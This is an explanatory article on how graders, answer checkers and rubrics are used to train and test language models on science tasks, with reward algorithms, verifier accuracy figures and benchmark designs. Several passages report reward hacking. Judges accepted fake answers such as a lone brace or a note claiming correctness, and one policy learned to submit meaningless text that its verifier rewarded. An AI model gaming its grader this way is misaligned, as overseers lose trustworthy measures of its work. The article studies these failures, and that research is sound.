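# Rubrics, verifiers and held-out evaluations for training and testing AI models in science

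## How graded scientific tasks are used to train and test language models

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, then adjust how it answers questions and carries out tasks in a second phase called post-training. Much of post-training now consists of having the model attempt problems, scoring its attempts, and changing the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers started with mathematics and programming because a short program can score the attempts. They now train models the same way on physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and use further scored tasks to measure the results. What a model learns from this training depends heavily on the scoring, and few scientific problems are as easy to score as simple arithmetic.

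### The training loop

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, and researchers call the model being trained the policy. In each round, the policy writes several responses to a question. The responses differ because the software picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. A grader then gives each response a numerical score, called the reward. The grader may be a program, a person or a second language model, called a judge. The simplest grader is a verifier that compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The software then uses the rewards to update the policy and moves to the next question.

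The update needs a yardstick, since a reward of 1 means less on an easy question than on a hard one. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the average reward of the responses to the same question. If the policy writes G responses and response i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

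$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, by an amount that grows with its size. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching: a cap on how much any one update can exploit a response, and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

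Suppose a question asks for the energy of a photon with a wavelength of 500 nanometres, and the answer key gives 2.48 electronvolts. The policy writes eight responses, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Suppose instead that one of the correct responses gave the energy in joules, as 3.97 × 10⁻¹⁹, and that the grader compares only the numbers. Only the other correct response earns a reward. Its advantage rises to about +2.65, while the answer in joules gets about −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. The update then makes the sound physics in the joules response less likely, along with the choice of unit.

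A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects, and a false positive is a wrong response that it accepts. If the grader in the example had accepted both correct answers and one wrong one, all three would have had an advantage of +1.29, and training would have reinforced the wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones. What counts as a grading error depends on what the designer wants to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, points out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is also a false positive.

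When every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. This is common, and *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework* (2026) reports a training run that skipped 57 of its 240 groups for this reason. Developers therefore look for questions that the policy gets right only some of the time. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each candidate question eight times and threw out the 413,000 that it solved every time. Sampling more responses per question also helps, and GRPO runs often sample far more than older methods do, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

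### The origin of verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave this kind of training its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Until then, reinforcement learning for language models mostly relied on a reward model, a network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. The Tülu developers replaced it with a function that checks correctness. They used the PPO algorithm and 29,946 prompts, none of them about science. About half came from two mathematics collections, and the other half were instructions that a program could check the model had followed. Their smaller model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set.

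DeepSeek made the approach famous two months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model post-trained only with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers and putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The developers did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit them.

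Science played a small part in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, in a form that was easy to grade. The training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, of which 46.5% were chemistry, 30.7% biology and 15.5% physics. Each question had four to eight options, so a random guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time, and the verifier would reward it as much as a careful derivation. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature* in September 2025, identifies hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power as the keys to the method, but reliable verifiers are scarce in most of science.

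### Reward and evaluation

Graders are also used in testing, where their mistakes have different consequences. The model stays fixed during an evaluation, so a wrong verdict affects only the score. In training, verdicts are used to update the model. If the model happens to produce a kind of response that the grader wrongly accepts, it may learn to produce that kind more and more often. Researchers call this reward hacking.

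Developers train a model on one set of questions and keep another set, the held-out evaluation, out of training to see whether the gains extend to new questions. The Tülu developers also divided their tests into two groups. They watched scores on one group throughout development and chose the final version of their smaller model by its scores on two of those benchmarks. Picking the best of many versions by a score tends to inflate that score, so they ran the second group, which included the graduate-level science test GPQA, only on finished models.

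Scores from inside the training loop can greatly overstate a model's ability. In *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework*, responses sampled from the model near the end of training scored about 0.95 for correctness. When tested on physics, the trained model got 49.74% of the plain numeric answers right and 6.25% of those in scientific notation. A different mix of questions may explain part of the gap, but no one could have predicted the test results from the training score. Even a held-out test is unreliable if its questions appear in the training text, a problem called contamination.

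### Why science is harder to grade than competition mathematics

The answer to a competition mathematics problem is usually one number or formula, but scientific answers also have units and depend on conventions about constants and rounding. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a question with a reference answer of 3.5 m/s, where judges were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. The Beam developers rewrote their questions to state the precision, the units and any constants needed. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) instead uses a grader that converts units, such as electronvolts to joules, before comparing values, and sends any answer its rules cannot settle to a judge. Rewriting the questions gives more consistent rewards, but the model no longer has to decide how precise a result should be, which is part of a scientist's work.

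Formulas are hard to check because one result can take many equivalent forms. *P1-VL* (2026), on physics olympiad problems, combines computer algebra with a model-based verifier meant to catch correct answers that the algebra misses. For problems in several parts, the reward is the fraction of parts answered correctly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested the popular rule-based checker math-verify on 168 answers that are hard to compare, which is close to a worst case. The checker's verdicts agreed with the true labels in 5.95% of cases. For more ordinary material, Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

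Many scientific questions have no short answer. Two experts explaining why a reaction favours one product, or what might have caused an odd measurement, can both be right in different words. Chen and colleagues sorted about a million questions, including mathematics, by whether a rule could check the reference answer. A rule could check 461,000 of the answers but not the other 545,000, even after the team had discarded the open-ended mathematics problems.

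Only experiments can settle some scientific questions. Experiments are slow, and two careful runs of the same one can disagree, so a correct prediction may look wrong. Training also needs more verdicts than any laboratory could supply. Training R1-Zero involved grading 512 responses at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* raises the prospect of using chemical or biological reagents to validate results in the real world. But it also reports that long evaluation times had kept the company from using reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering, where checking an answer means running code rather than a physical experiment.

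### Where the questions come from

Textbooks and exams are the oldest source of graded tasks, since they come with answers. In *SCP-116K*, Lu, Tan and colleagues (2025) built an automated pipeline that extracts problems and their solutions from university-level science material, and published about 116,000 pairs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) started from a release of the same collection with 274,000 problem–solution pairs. Its developers dropped problems without a solution in the source text, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the remaining solutions with DeepSeek-R1's answers, and kept the 25,000 problems where the two matched. This kind of filter removes problems with faulty answer keys, but it also removes any that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, including many of the hard ones.

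TextbookReasoning, introduced in *MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025), is probably the largest question set built from textbooks. Language models split 12,800 university-level books into chunks, extracted 945,683 questions with answers, filled in missing context and reasoning, and discarded duplicates, defective items and overlaps with known tests. About 652,000 questions remained. Some 65% of these are mathematics, because mathematics textbooks contain more usable questions. The models found them in 63% of the chunks from mathematics books, against about 11% in physics and chemistry and 6% in biology. The Beam developers drew on open collections, commercial vendors and their own synthetic questions, and their pool was also 65% mathematics.

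Models can also write the questions. An early set, CAMEL, has 20,000 physics problems written by GPT-4. For *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model read web documents, write 2.8 million self-contained questions and, where the document allowed, supply a reference answer. No person checked them. About 82% of the questions have a reference answer, but for half of all the questions that answer is ten words or longer, too long to grade by simple matching. The public release, natural_reasoning, holds about 1.1 million questions. Fan and colleagues distrust such answer keys because the web is now full of machine-written text and models make things up. Their own pipeline also relies on models to refine the textbook answers, but it starts from text that a human expert wrote.

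Commissioned experts produce far fewer questions, and much of their work is used in tests. GPQA has 448 questions, all written by specialists. *SciDA* (Zhou, Miao and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its problems from published books and olympiads, but more than 20% are original or privately held problems from olympiad medalists, coaches and university professors. Some questions also come from scientific papers, mostly through larger collections that include textbooks and websites.

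These collections reuse one another's questions. MegaScience, with 1.25 million items, combines TextbookReasoning with 436,000 questions from natural_reasoning and 173,000 from Nemotron-Science, a set with model-written answers. Fan and colleagues used it to train models on worked solutions, without reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues then drew on both MegaScience and natural_reasoning for their million questions. Adding up the advertised sizes therefore overstates the amount of distinct material, and a wrong reference answer in one set can appear in several others.

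### Three designs and four disputes

Developers use three designs to deal with the difficulty of grading science. The first uses only questions whose final answer a program can check against a reference. In the second, a judge scores each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that usually applies to a single question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) feeds such scores into the same GRPO loop and treats the checked answer as a rubric with one criterion. The third gives the model an environment, which is a task with its files, tools and grader, and then runs the model's code, repeats the study or measures the outcome. Supporters and critics of these designs disagree on four questions: how much grader error training can tolerate, whether a higher rubric score means a better scientific answer, whether low test scores reflect the models or faults in the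 tests, and whether anyone can keep a test unseen by the models it is meant to measure.

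## The case for grading only final answers that a program can check

A developer who grades only final answers can use a very simple grader. Every question has an answer that a program can compare with a key, and nothing else in the response affects the reward. Gupta and Joshi list the usual attractions: the reward takes little compute, it needs no human annotation, and most researchers have assumed that a policy cannot easily game it.

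Checking answers with a program instead of a model saves little money for a company that trains large models. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) paid $13.09 to have GPT-4o judge 6,122 responses against reference answers, or about a fifth of a cent each. At that rate, the 5.3 million verdicts in R1-Zero's training would have cost around $11,000. The time saved matters more. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added a small judge model to a training run, and training took 25.7% longer even though they used the judge only on answers that a program had already rejected.

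A better argument is that a program gives the same verdict on the same response every time, whereas a judge's verdicts depend on how the developer words its instructions. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) swapped one reasonable prompt for another, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at checking answers fell from 88.7% to 75.4% on one test. But a program's verdicts can depend on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which two configurations of the same checking library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of rewritten answers that were all mathematically identical to the reference. Other researchers can reproduce a checker's scores only if they know its version and settings.

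The strongest argument for having a program check final answers is that it is harder to manipulate. A judge processes the response as language, so wording can sway its verdict. Huang and colleagues took 471 mathematics questions and gave various judges fake answers, such as a lone opening brace, gibberish, or a sentence assuring the judge that the answer was correct. One small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of the fakes of one type. The 72-billion-parameter model in the same series accepted 37.8% of them, though a general-purpose model of that size accepted none. A program that looks for a number would find none in a brace or gibberish and give a score of zero. This matters most in training because of the risk of reward hacking.

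### Writing a question that a program can grade

These advantages depend on the question having one defined answer that is hard to guess, unlike the answers to DeepSeek-R1's multiple-choice science questions. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for research-level problems with solutions that were easy to verify but hard to guess, and collected 50 for *TheoPhysEval*. In one problem, about particles that drift around a pair of vortices, the solver has to compute three areas and add them with weights of 1, 100,000 and 1,000,000. The sum has no physical meaning, but nobody is likely to guess it. The answer to another problem is a ratio to one decimal place, which leaves far fewer plausible guesses.

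The question also has to specify every choice that two correct solvers might make differently, which can take a lot of text. For example, a problem about an electron orbiting a fixed charge, in a modified version of electromagnetism, states the sign convention for the metric and gives some constants to more than a dozen digits. It asks for three times, in attoseconds to four decimal places, after a set keyword, and adds that an event at time zero does not count. After the final runs, an automated analysis still found two prompts that had left a convention open, and Chandra and colleagues had to revise the answer key to allow for the choices the models had made.

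Questions whose answer is a formula need more work. One of the 50 problems asks for the rate at which axions, hypothetical low-mass particles that may make up dark matter, turn into photons by scattering off the electrons in an insulating material. Two correct solvers might use different symbols for the same quantity, or one might leave an integral that the other has worked out. A language model could translate each answer into standard notation before a program compared it with the key, but Chandra and colleagues did not want to add that source of error.

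They kept the question and supplied numbers to put into the formula. They began with a description of how the material absorbs energy:

$$L(\omega)=\tfrac{1}{2}\pi\,\omega_p\,\delta(\omega-\omega_p)$$

Here L is the imaginary part of −1/ε_L, where ε_L is the material's dielectric function, and ω is the energy the axion transfers to the material. The delta function δ is zero except where ω equals ω_p, so the material absorbs energy only in amounts of ω_p, which the question sets at 16.6 electronvolts (eV). The question also gives an axion-photon coupling of 10⁻¹⁰ per GeV, a refractive index of 1.5 and an axion speed of one thousandth of the speed of light. The solver must report the rate for axion masses of 25 eV and 15 eV, in that order and in scientific notation.

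The solver still has to derive the formula, since the list of constants does not show how to combine them. In their conversions, Chandra and colleagues also supplied values for irrelevant quantities, which makes it harder to work backwards from the list. The two masses also test whether the solver understands the result. A slow 25 eV axion can give 16.6 eV to the material and leave 8.4 eV for the photon. A 15 eV axion cannot supply the 16.6 eV, so its rate should be zero. A solver who puts the numbers into the formula without noticing this threshold will get the rate wrong.

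The conversion leaves part of the original question untested. That question asked about both fast and slow axions, but the numbers cover only slow ones, so a mistake in the fast-axion half of the derivation doesn't affect the grade. One problem, which could not be converted, shows a curve and asks for a differential equation of at most five terms whose solution matches it. Chandra and colleagues kept this problem because researchers do meet such problems, and it was the only one that no model solved.

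### Inside an answer checker

Chen, Yu and colleagues describe the checker's task as two functions, one inside the other:

$$E(q, r, a_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \psi\big(\varepsilon(q, r),\, a_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The inner function ε extracts the final answer from the response r, given the question q. The outer function ψ compares that answer with the reference a_ref and returns 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether two answers are equivalent.

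In the earlier question about a 500-nanometre photon, the key gives 2.48 eV and a response gives 3.97 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The response will probably also mention the wavelength, the frequency and Planck's constant, and the checker must find the number meant as the answer. Developers usually tell the model to put its answer in a box or after a fixed phrase, but models do not always comply, and some change their answer halfway through. Chen, Yu and colleagues told their human annotators to use the later answer if the response had derived it by calculation, and to mark the response wrong if it never settled on one. Extracting the answer can matter as much as comparing it with the key, and Gupta and Joshi report that extraction can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

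The checker next normalises the answer by rewriting it in a standard form. It repairs small errors in the typesetting code, treats "alpha" and "α" as the same symbol, and reads "12,000" and "1.2 × 10⁴" as the same number. It then converts units, so 3.97 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules in the example becomes 2.478 eV. Some developers avoid this step by telling the model to leave the unit out of the box, as Zheng and colleagues did when they collected responses. This makes the comparison easier, but the checker can no longer catch a wrong unit.

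The converted value still differs from the key by about 0.09%, purely because of rounding. The checker therefore needs a tolerance, and a common rule accepts an answer a if

$$|a - a_{\mathrm{ref}}| \le \max\big(t_{\mathrm{rel}}\,|a_{\mathrm{ref}}|,\; t_{\mathrm{abs}}\big)$$

where t_rel is the relative tolerance and t_abs the absolute one. With a relative tolerance of 1%, the checker accepts 2.478 eV and also a rounded 2.5 eV. At 0.1% it accepts only the first, and at 0.01% it rejects both.

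No single tolerance suits every question. The axion rate contains the square of the coupling, which is a factor of 10⁻³⁸ when energies are in electronvolts. An absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would therefore accept any tiny number as the rate for the 25 eV axion. A relative tolerance works there, but for the 15 eV axion, whose rate should be zero, it accepts only an exact zero. A relative tolerance can also be too loose for large counts, where an error of one makes the answer wrong, though the same error would be harmless in a measured length. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, as a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 would.

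If the answer is a formula, the checker passes it to a computer algebra system, which can subtract one expression from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero. This should show, for example, that ln(a/b) equals −ln(b/a). The checker must also distinguish equations from expressions, because multiplying both sides of an equation by two leaves its meaning unchanged, but multiplying a bare expression by two changes its value. When a question has several answers, a well-designed checker pairs each submitted value with only one reference value. Otherwise, if the key lists frequencies of 1.00 and 1.01 hertz and the tolerance is 2%, a response that gives only 1.00 would match both.

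*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) built most of these steps into a test on inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers or other drivers compress a capsule of fuel until it fuses. The group, from Los Alamos National Laboratory and NVIDIA, asked 22 models the same 250 questions three times. The grading pipeline first gives zero to refusals and to empty, truncated or unreadable responses. It then checks numbers against relative and absolute tolerances, assesses units separately, pairs multiple values one to one, and tests formulas with computer algebra.

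The physicists also wanted to grade the method, so three judges apply these checks as part of a rubric. For a numerical question, the value counts for 55% of the score, units and dimensions for 15%, the method for 20%, and assumptions and uncertainty for 10%. A correct value with an invalid derivation can earn at most 70%, and a critical physics error caps the score at 40% even if the final number matches. Grading the method brings back the problem of repeatability. Pairs of judges agreed on rubric points only 59.8% to 76.0% of the time, and on one attempt a judge gave full marks where the other two had found a critical error and given 40%. A program that checks only final answers would avoid these disagreements, but it would give full marks to a correct value with an invalid derivation.

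### How accurate rule-based checkers are

Gupta and Joshi's figures for rule-based checkers in mathematics and general science come from Huang and colleagues, who first tested the checkers on fixed responses and then used them in training. For the test, they took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, including some from science, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

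The team tested three widely used programs. Verl's checker mostly matches text, while the Qwen-Math checker and Hugging Face's math-verify can interpret mathematical notation. On a strong reasoning model's responses to mathematics problems, precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) was at least 0.99, and recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted) ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. The correct answers that were rejected included 45° where the key had π/4.

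For science, the team used WebInstruct-Verified, which covers physics but also subjects such as finance. Precision stayed high, at 1.00 for Verl and Qwen-Math and 0.98 for math-verify, but recall fell to 0.35 for Verl, 0.58 for Qwen-Math and 0.47 for math-verify. If a policy trains with one of these checkers, almost every reward it gets is for a correct answer, but roughly half of its correct answers get no reward. The problem also grows as models improve. In mathematics, the checkers' recall was lower on responses from stronger models, which solve more complicated questions whose answers are harder to match.

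### Adding a model to the checker

Huang and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers with a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model rechecks every response that math-verify rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared several models as the second checker. One was an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another was general-verifier, a model of the same size that a different group had trained to check answers. The third was their own, made by training the off-the-shelf model on about 20,000 examples of correct checking. This training seemed to work. On the responses that math-verify had rejected, the model's precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

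The table shows the best scores of the trained policies. Each mathematics column gives the average over six tests after training on either DeepScaleR or Skywork-OR1. The science column gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, after training on WebInstruct-Verified.

| Source of reward | Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | Mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
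| None (untrained policy) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With off-the-shelf model | 57.3 | – | – |
| With general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With the team's own verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Where the second model worked, it improved scores in all three settings. The 3.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond looks the largest, but that test has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to about seven questions, and chance could explain much of it. Scores also rose in both mathematics settings, which makes the gain more believable.

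The team's own verifier did badly as a source of reward, even though it was more accurate than the model it came from. In the DeepScaleR run, the reward surged after about 450 steps. GPT-4o's grades on a sample of responses from each checkpoint did not rise with it, and towards the end they fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted both. In the science run, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 200 steps, and the policy ended slightly below where it had started.

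Supporters of purely rule-based checking can point to this collapse, since math-verify alone never caused one. But the same experiments show that such conservative checking has a drawback, because policies trained with a working hybrid did better. Accuracy on fixed responses was also a poor predictor of which hybrids would work. Fake answers had easily fooled the off-the-shelf model in the tests, yet no policy exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find its flaws. If so, a stronger policy might find them.

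### Verifiers trained to compare answers

Other groups have trained models for this one job. Chen, Yu and colleagues built xVerify from responses by 19 language models to questions from 24 test collections, including GPQA. GPT-4o labelled every response twice. People then labelled all of the test data, but in the training data they labelled only the harder mathematics and the cases where GPT-4o's two labels disagreed. The team added variants with reworded answers and equivalent expressions, which brought the training set to 43,204 examples. They trained 14 versions, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first.

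All 14 versions were about 97% accurate on the main test and about 96% on questions from collections they had not trained on. GPT-4o did about as well, and no rule-based system reached 80%. The comparison is a little unfair to the rule-based systems, because the test included sentiment labels and short verbal answers that some of them were not designed to handle. Math-verify, for example, scored 65.9% overall but 86.7% on mathematics.

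Zheng and colleagues built a harder test, with 500 examples each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general questions. They favoured cases where five language models disagreed, and 150 of the examples in each subject were rewritten versions of the reference answer. Half of the examples are correct answers, so guessing would score about 50%. An 8-billion-parameter xVerify model scored 75.2% overall and only 55.6% on the physics questions.

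Zheng and colleagues' own model, SCI-Verifier, does write out its reasoning. They trained it on about 14,000 examples, first to imitate short explanations from larger models and then by reinforcement learning with a penalty for excessive length. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.3% overall, against 84.9% for GPT-5. It beat GPT-5 in physics (79.6% against 74.6%) and biology (94.4% against 89.0%) but trailed in chemistry (80.6% against 88.0%). The comparison favours SCI-Verifier because its training data came from the same process that produced the test. But it also did about as well as GPT-5 on two tests by other groups, so its skill is not confined to its own data.

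In science, whether two answers are equivalent is often debatable. Zheng and colleagues gave language models examples of how to rewrite answers. For ethanol as the solvent in a reaction, the examples included "EtOH" and the formula C2H5OH, which both mean ethanol, but also "polar protic solvent", which describes many other liquids. For a temperature of 80 °C, they included "ice bath", which is near 0 °C. Models and people screened the results afterwards, and human experts had to agree on every label in the test. But language models supplied most of the labels in the training set, and a verifier trained on labels that are too lenient will reward answers that don't match the reference. Equivalence can be even harder to judge in biology. If the task is to design a protein that folds into a given shape, a sequence with a few substitutions may be just as correct as the reference, and only a structural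 prediction or an experiment could show whether it is.

Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning made verifiers more accurate, but Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that reason before their verdict were easier to fool. A fake answer can steer the reasoning, which then determines the verdict. In the tests with fake answers, a 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted at most about 1% of any main type, while general-verifier accepted up to 28.5%.

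Huang and colleagues then used that version of xVerify as the second model in their hybrid. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training on DeepScaleR, with no late collapse. The policy scored 21.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 15.3% for math-verify alone and 20.4% for the best of the other hybrids. The competition has only 30 problems, so the lead over that other hybrid is less than half a problem. The result is better evidence that xVerify is safe to train against than that it produces stronger policies, and it comes from mathematics. SCI-Verifier has the better record on difficult scientific answers, but Zheng and colleagues' main experiments test it only on fixed responses, so they don't show whether a policy could learn to fool it.

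### Sound reasoning and open questions

The main objection to grading only final answers is that a correct answer can rest on wrong reasoning. One TheoPhysEval problem asks the solver to prove a result about random walks and then report a coefficient for three values of a parameter. The grader checks only these three numbers, so a solver who skips the proof and finds them another way gets full credit. Training could reinforce faulty reasoning, because GRPO makes everything in a rewarded response more likely, including a wrong step that happened not to affect the result. Radha and colleagues' 70% cap shows that working physicists do not consider a correct value with an invalid derivation a full answer.

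Defenders can reply that a well-made question leaves little room for luck. Flawed reasoning often leads to the right option out of four, but it seldom gives a number correct to several digits, and a wrong formula is unlikely to agree with the right one at three separate points. They can also argue that the alternative, grading the reasoning, requires a model, and that style easily sways a model's scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained a policy against a model that scored each step. When the researchers rephrased the policy's responses without changing the logic, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. These replies are persuasive for calculations but weaker where a shortcut gives the right number every time, because training will reinforce the shortcut as much as a correct derivation.

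Much of science also has no single answer to check. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in the work, after building a theory, choosing a question and making it calculable. Even within theoretical physics, they found hard, checkable problems more easily in quantum field theory than in other fields. A training set built from such problems would over-represent work that is easy to check. In the fusion test, 29% of the questions called for qualitative reasoning, with no number or formula to compare.

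The more careful defenders accept this limit. Huang and colleagues recommend rule-based checkers only where both precision and recall are high, and hybrid checkers elsewhere, preferably with a verifier that gives its verdict directly. On this view, calculation is one of several skills and is worth training because it can be graded well, just as physics courses have long examined it separately. How far this skill carries over to the rest of research is less clear. Chandra and colleagues, whose best model solved 49 of the 50 problems, say that current models are poor at switching to a more tractable question when they get stuck, and that the new problems they propose often focus on uninteresting details. Although these are impressions rather than measurements, they suggest that a model can become very good at checkable problems without learning to choose worthwhile ones.

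## The case for rubrics written for each question and scored by a language model

One question in a medical training set describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood has become dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit, 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A doctor would want a response to explain why the first dose should be so much smaller than the calculated one, and to warn against overcorrection. A program could check for the number 150 but not for the explanation or the warning.

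Gunjal and colleagues, who built this training set at the data company Scale AI, argue that a rubric suits such questions better than a single check. Their rubric for this question has seven criteria, including the formula, the dose and the reason for a partial correction. Research plans and scientific explanations also need to be judged on several qualities. For example, a plan can respect every constraint a researcher has set and still lack a control experiment. With a rubric, developers have to decide before training what a good response contains and how much each part matters. A reward model trained on people's preferences leaves those decisions implicit, and it often learns to reward superficial features such as length and formatting.

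A rubric also gives the judge information that the policy lacks, so the judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) even use a copy of the untrained policy as the judge. The copy can't write better research plans than the policy could before training, but given a list of what a plan needs, it can often identify what is missing.

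### Rubrics written by experts

The best-known expert rubrics are those in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for it, roughly ten per conversation, and a language model grades the responses. On a related test, HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, according to a September 2026 comparison by the software company Vellum. Those scores are adjusted for length because a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion.

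OpenAI used the same approach for research problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Its test, *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has two parts. For the Olympiad part, 42 former medalists and national team coaches wrote problems with short answers. For the Research part, 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote problems like those that come up in their own projects. Each Research problem should take at least three to five hours to solve and has a 10-point rubric.

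Every problem went through creation, review, resolution and revision. The writer of a Research problem supplied a rubric and a worked solution that would earn full marks. At least two other specialists then checked the problem, and it was dropped if any disagreement did not end in consensus. Experts reviewed the whole set a final time. The writers also tried their problems on OpenAI's own models, and discarded or heavily modified those the models did well on. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the test to be somewhat harder for OpenAI's models than for others. They published 60 of the more than 200 Research problems, 20 in each of the three subjects, and withheld the rest to help detect contamination.

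The writers' guidelines call for criteria that are independent of one another and state a specific condition, such as writing down a particular equation. One physics problem concerns waves in a magnetised plasma whose electrons have different temperatures along and across the magnetic field. A solver earns one point for restricting the analysis to the first two harmonics, one for the general relation between the wave's frequency and wavelength, and 1.5 for the condition under which the wave becomes unstable. A solver who makes an algebraic mistake near the end keeps the earlier points.

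OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes a graded response to a chemistry problem about phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped dye molecules. The problem asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in the ring affects the molecule. The response earns a full point for correctly describing the limits of the traditional synthesis, and half a point each for its general remarks on magnetic resonance spectra and on electrochemistry. It earns nothing for the new synthetic route or for the reactivity of the products, where the rubric requires specific reactions. The response is fluent, and a judge without the rubric might well have given it a high grade.

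The judge is GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to high. It receives the problem, the rubric and the response, works through the criteria one by one, and reports a total. It is instructed to treat the rubric as correct even if it disagrees. This ties the scores to the experts' judgment, but also to any mistakes in the rubric. Writers had to keep the overall gap between human and model marks to half a point or less. Wang and colleagues say the two did not differ meaningfully, but they report no agreement statistics.

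A response passes if it earns at least 7 of the 10 points, and a model's score is the share of its attempts that pass, averaged over 30 trials. Raising every response from 6.5 points to 7 would therefore raise a model's score from zero to 100%. In the first round of testing, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for the lead on the Research part at 25%, while GPT-5.2 reached 77% on the Olympiad part. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer had raised its Research score from 18% to 25%.

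Scores have risen since. Wizwand's May 2026 leaderboard, *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, lists ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro at 33.4%, GPT-5.2 at 25.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.3%. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* leaderboard lists Meta's Muse Spark at 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra and other newer models may have scored higher.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed problem statement leaves out deciding what to investigate, which is a large part of research. They also did not have human experts take the test, so nobody knows what score a good specialist would get.

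### Rubrics written by language models

Forty-five scientists produced a little over 200 research problems. Training takes tens of thousands, so developers have language models write the rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues gave a model a question and its reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a category. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid, important ones cover key reasoning, optional ones cover helpful extras, and pitfalls cover common mistakes or omissions. Each criterion had to make sense by itself, so that the judge could apply it without outside knowledge. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote rubrics for about 20,000 science questions, and GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

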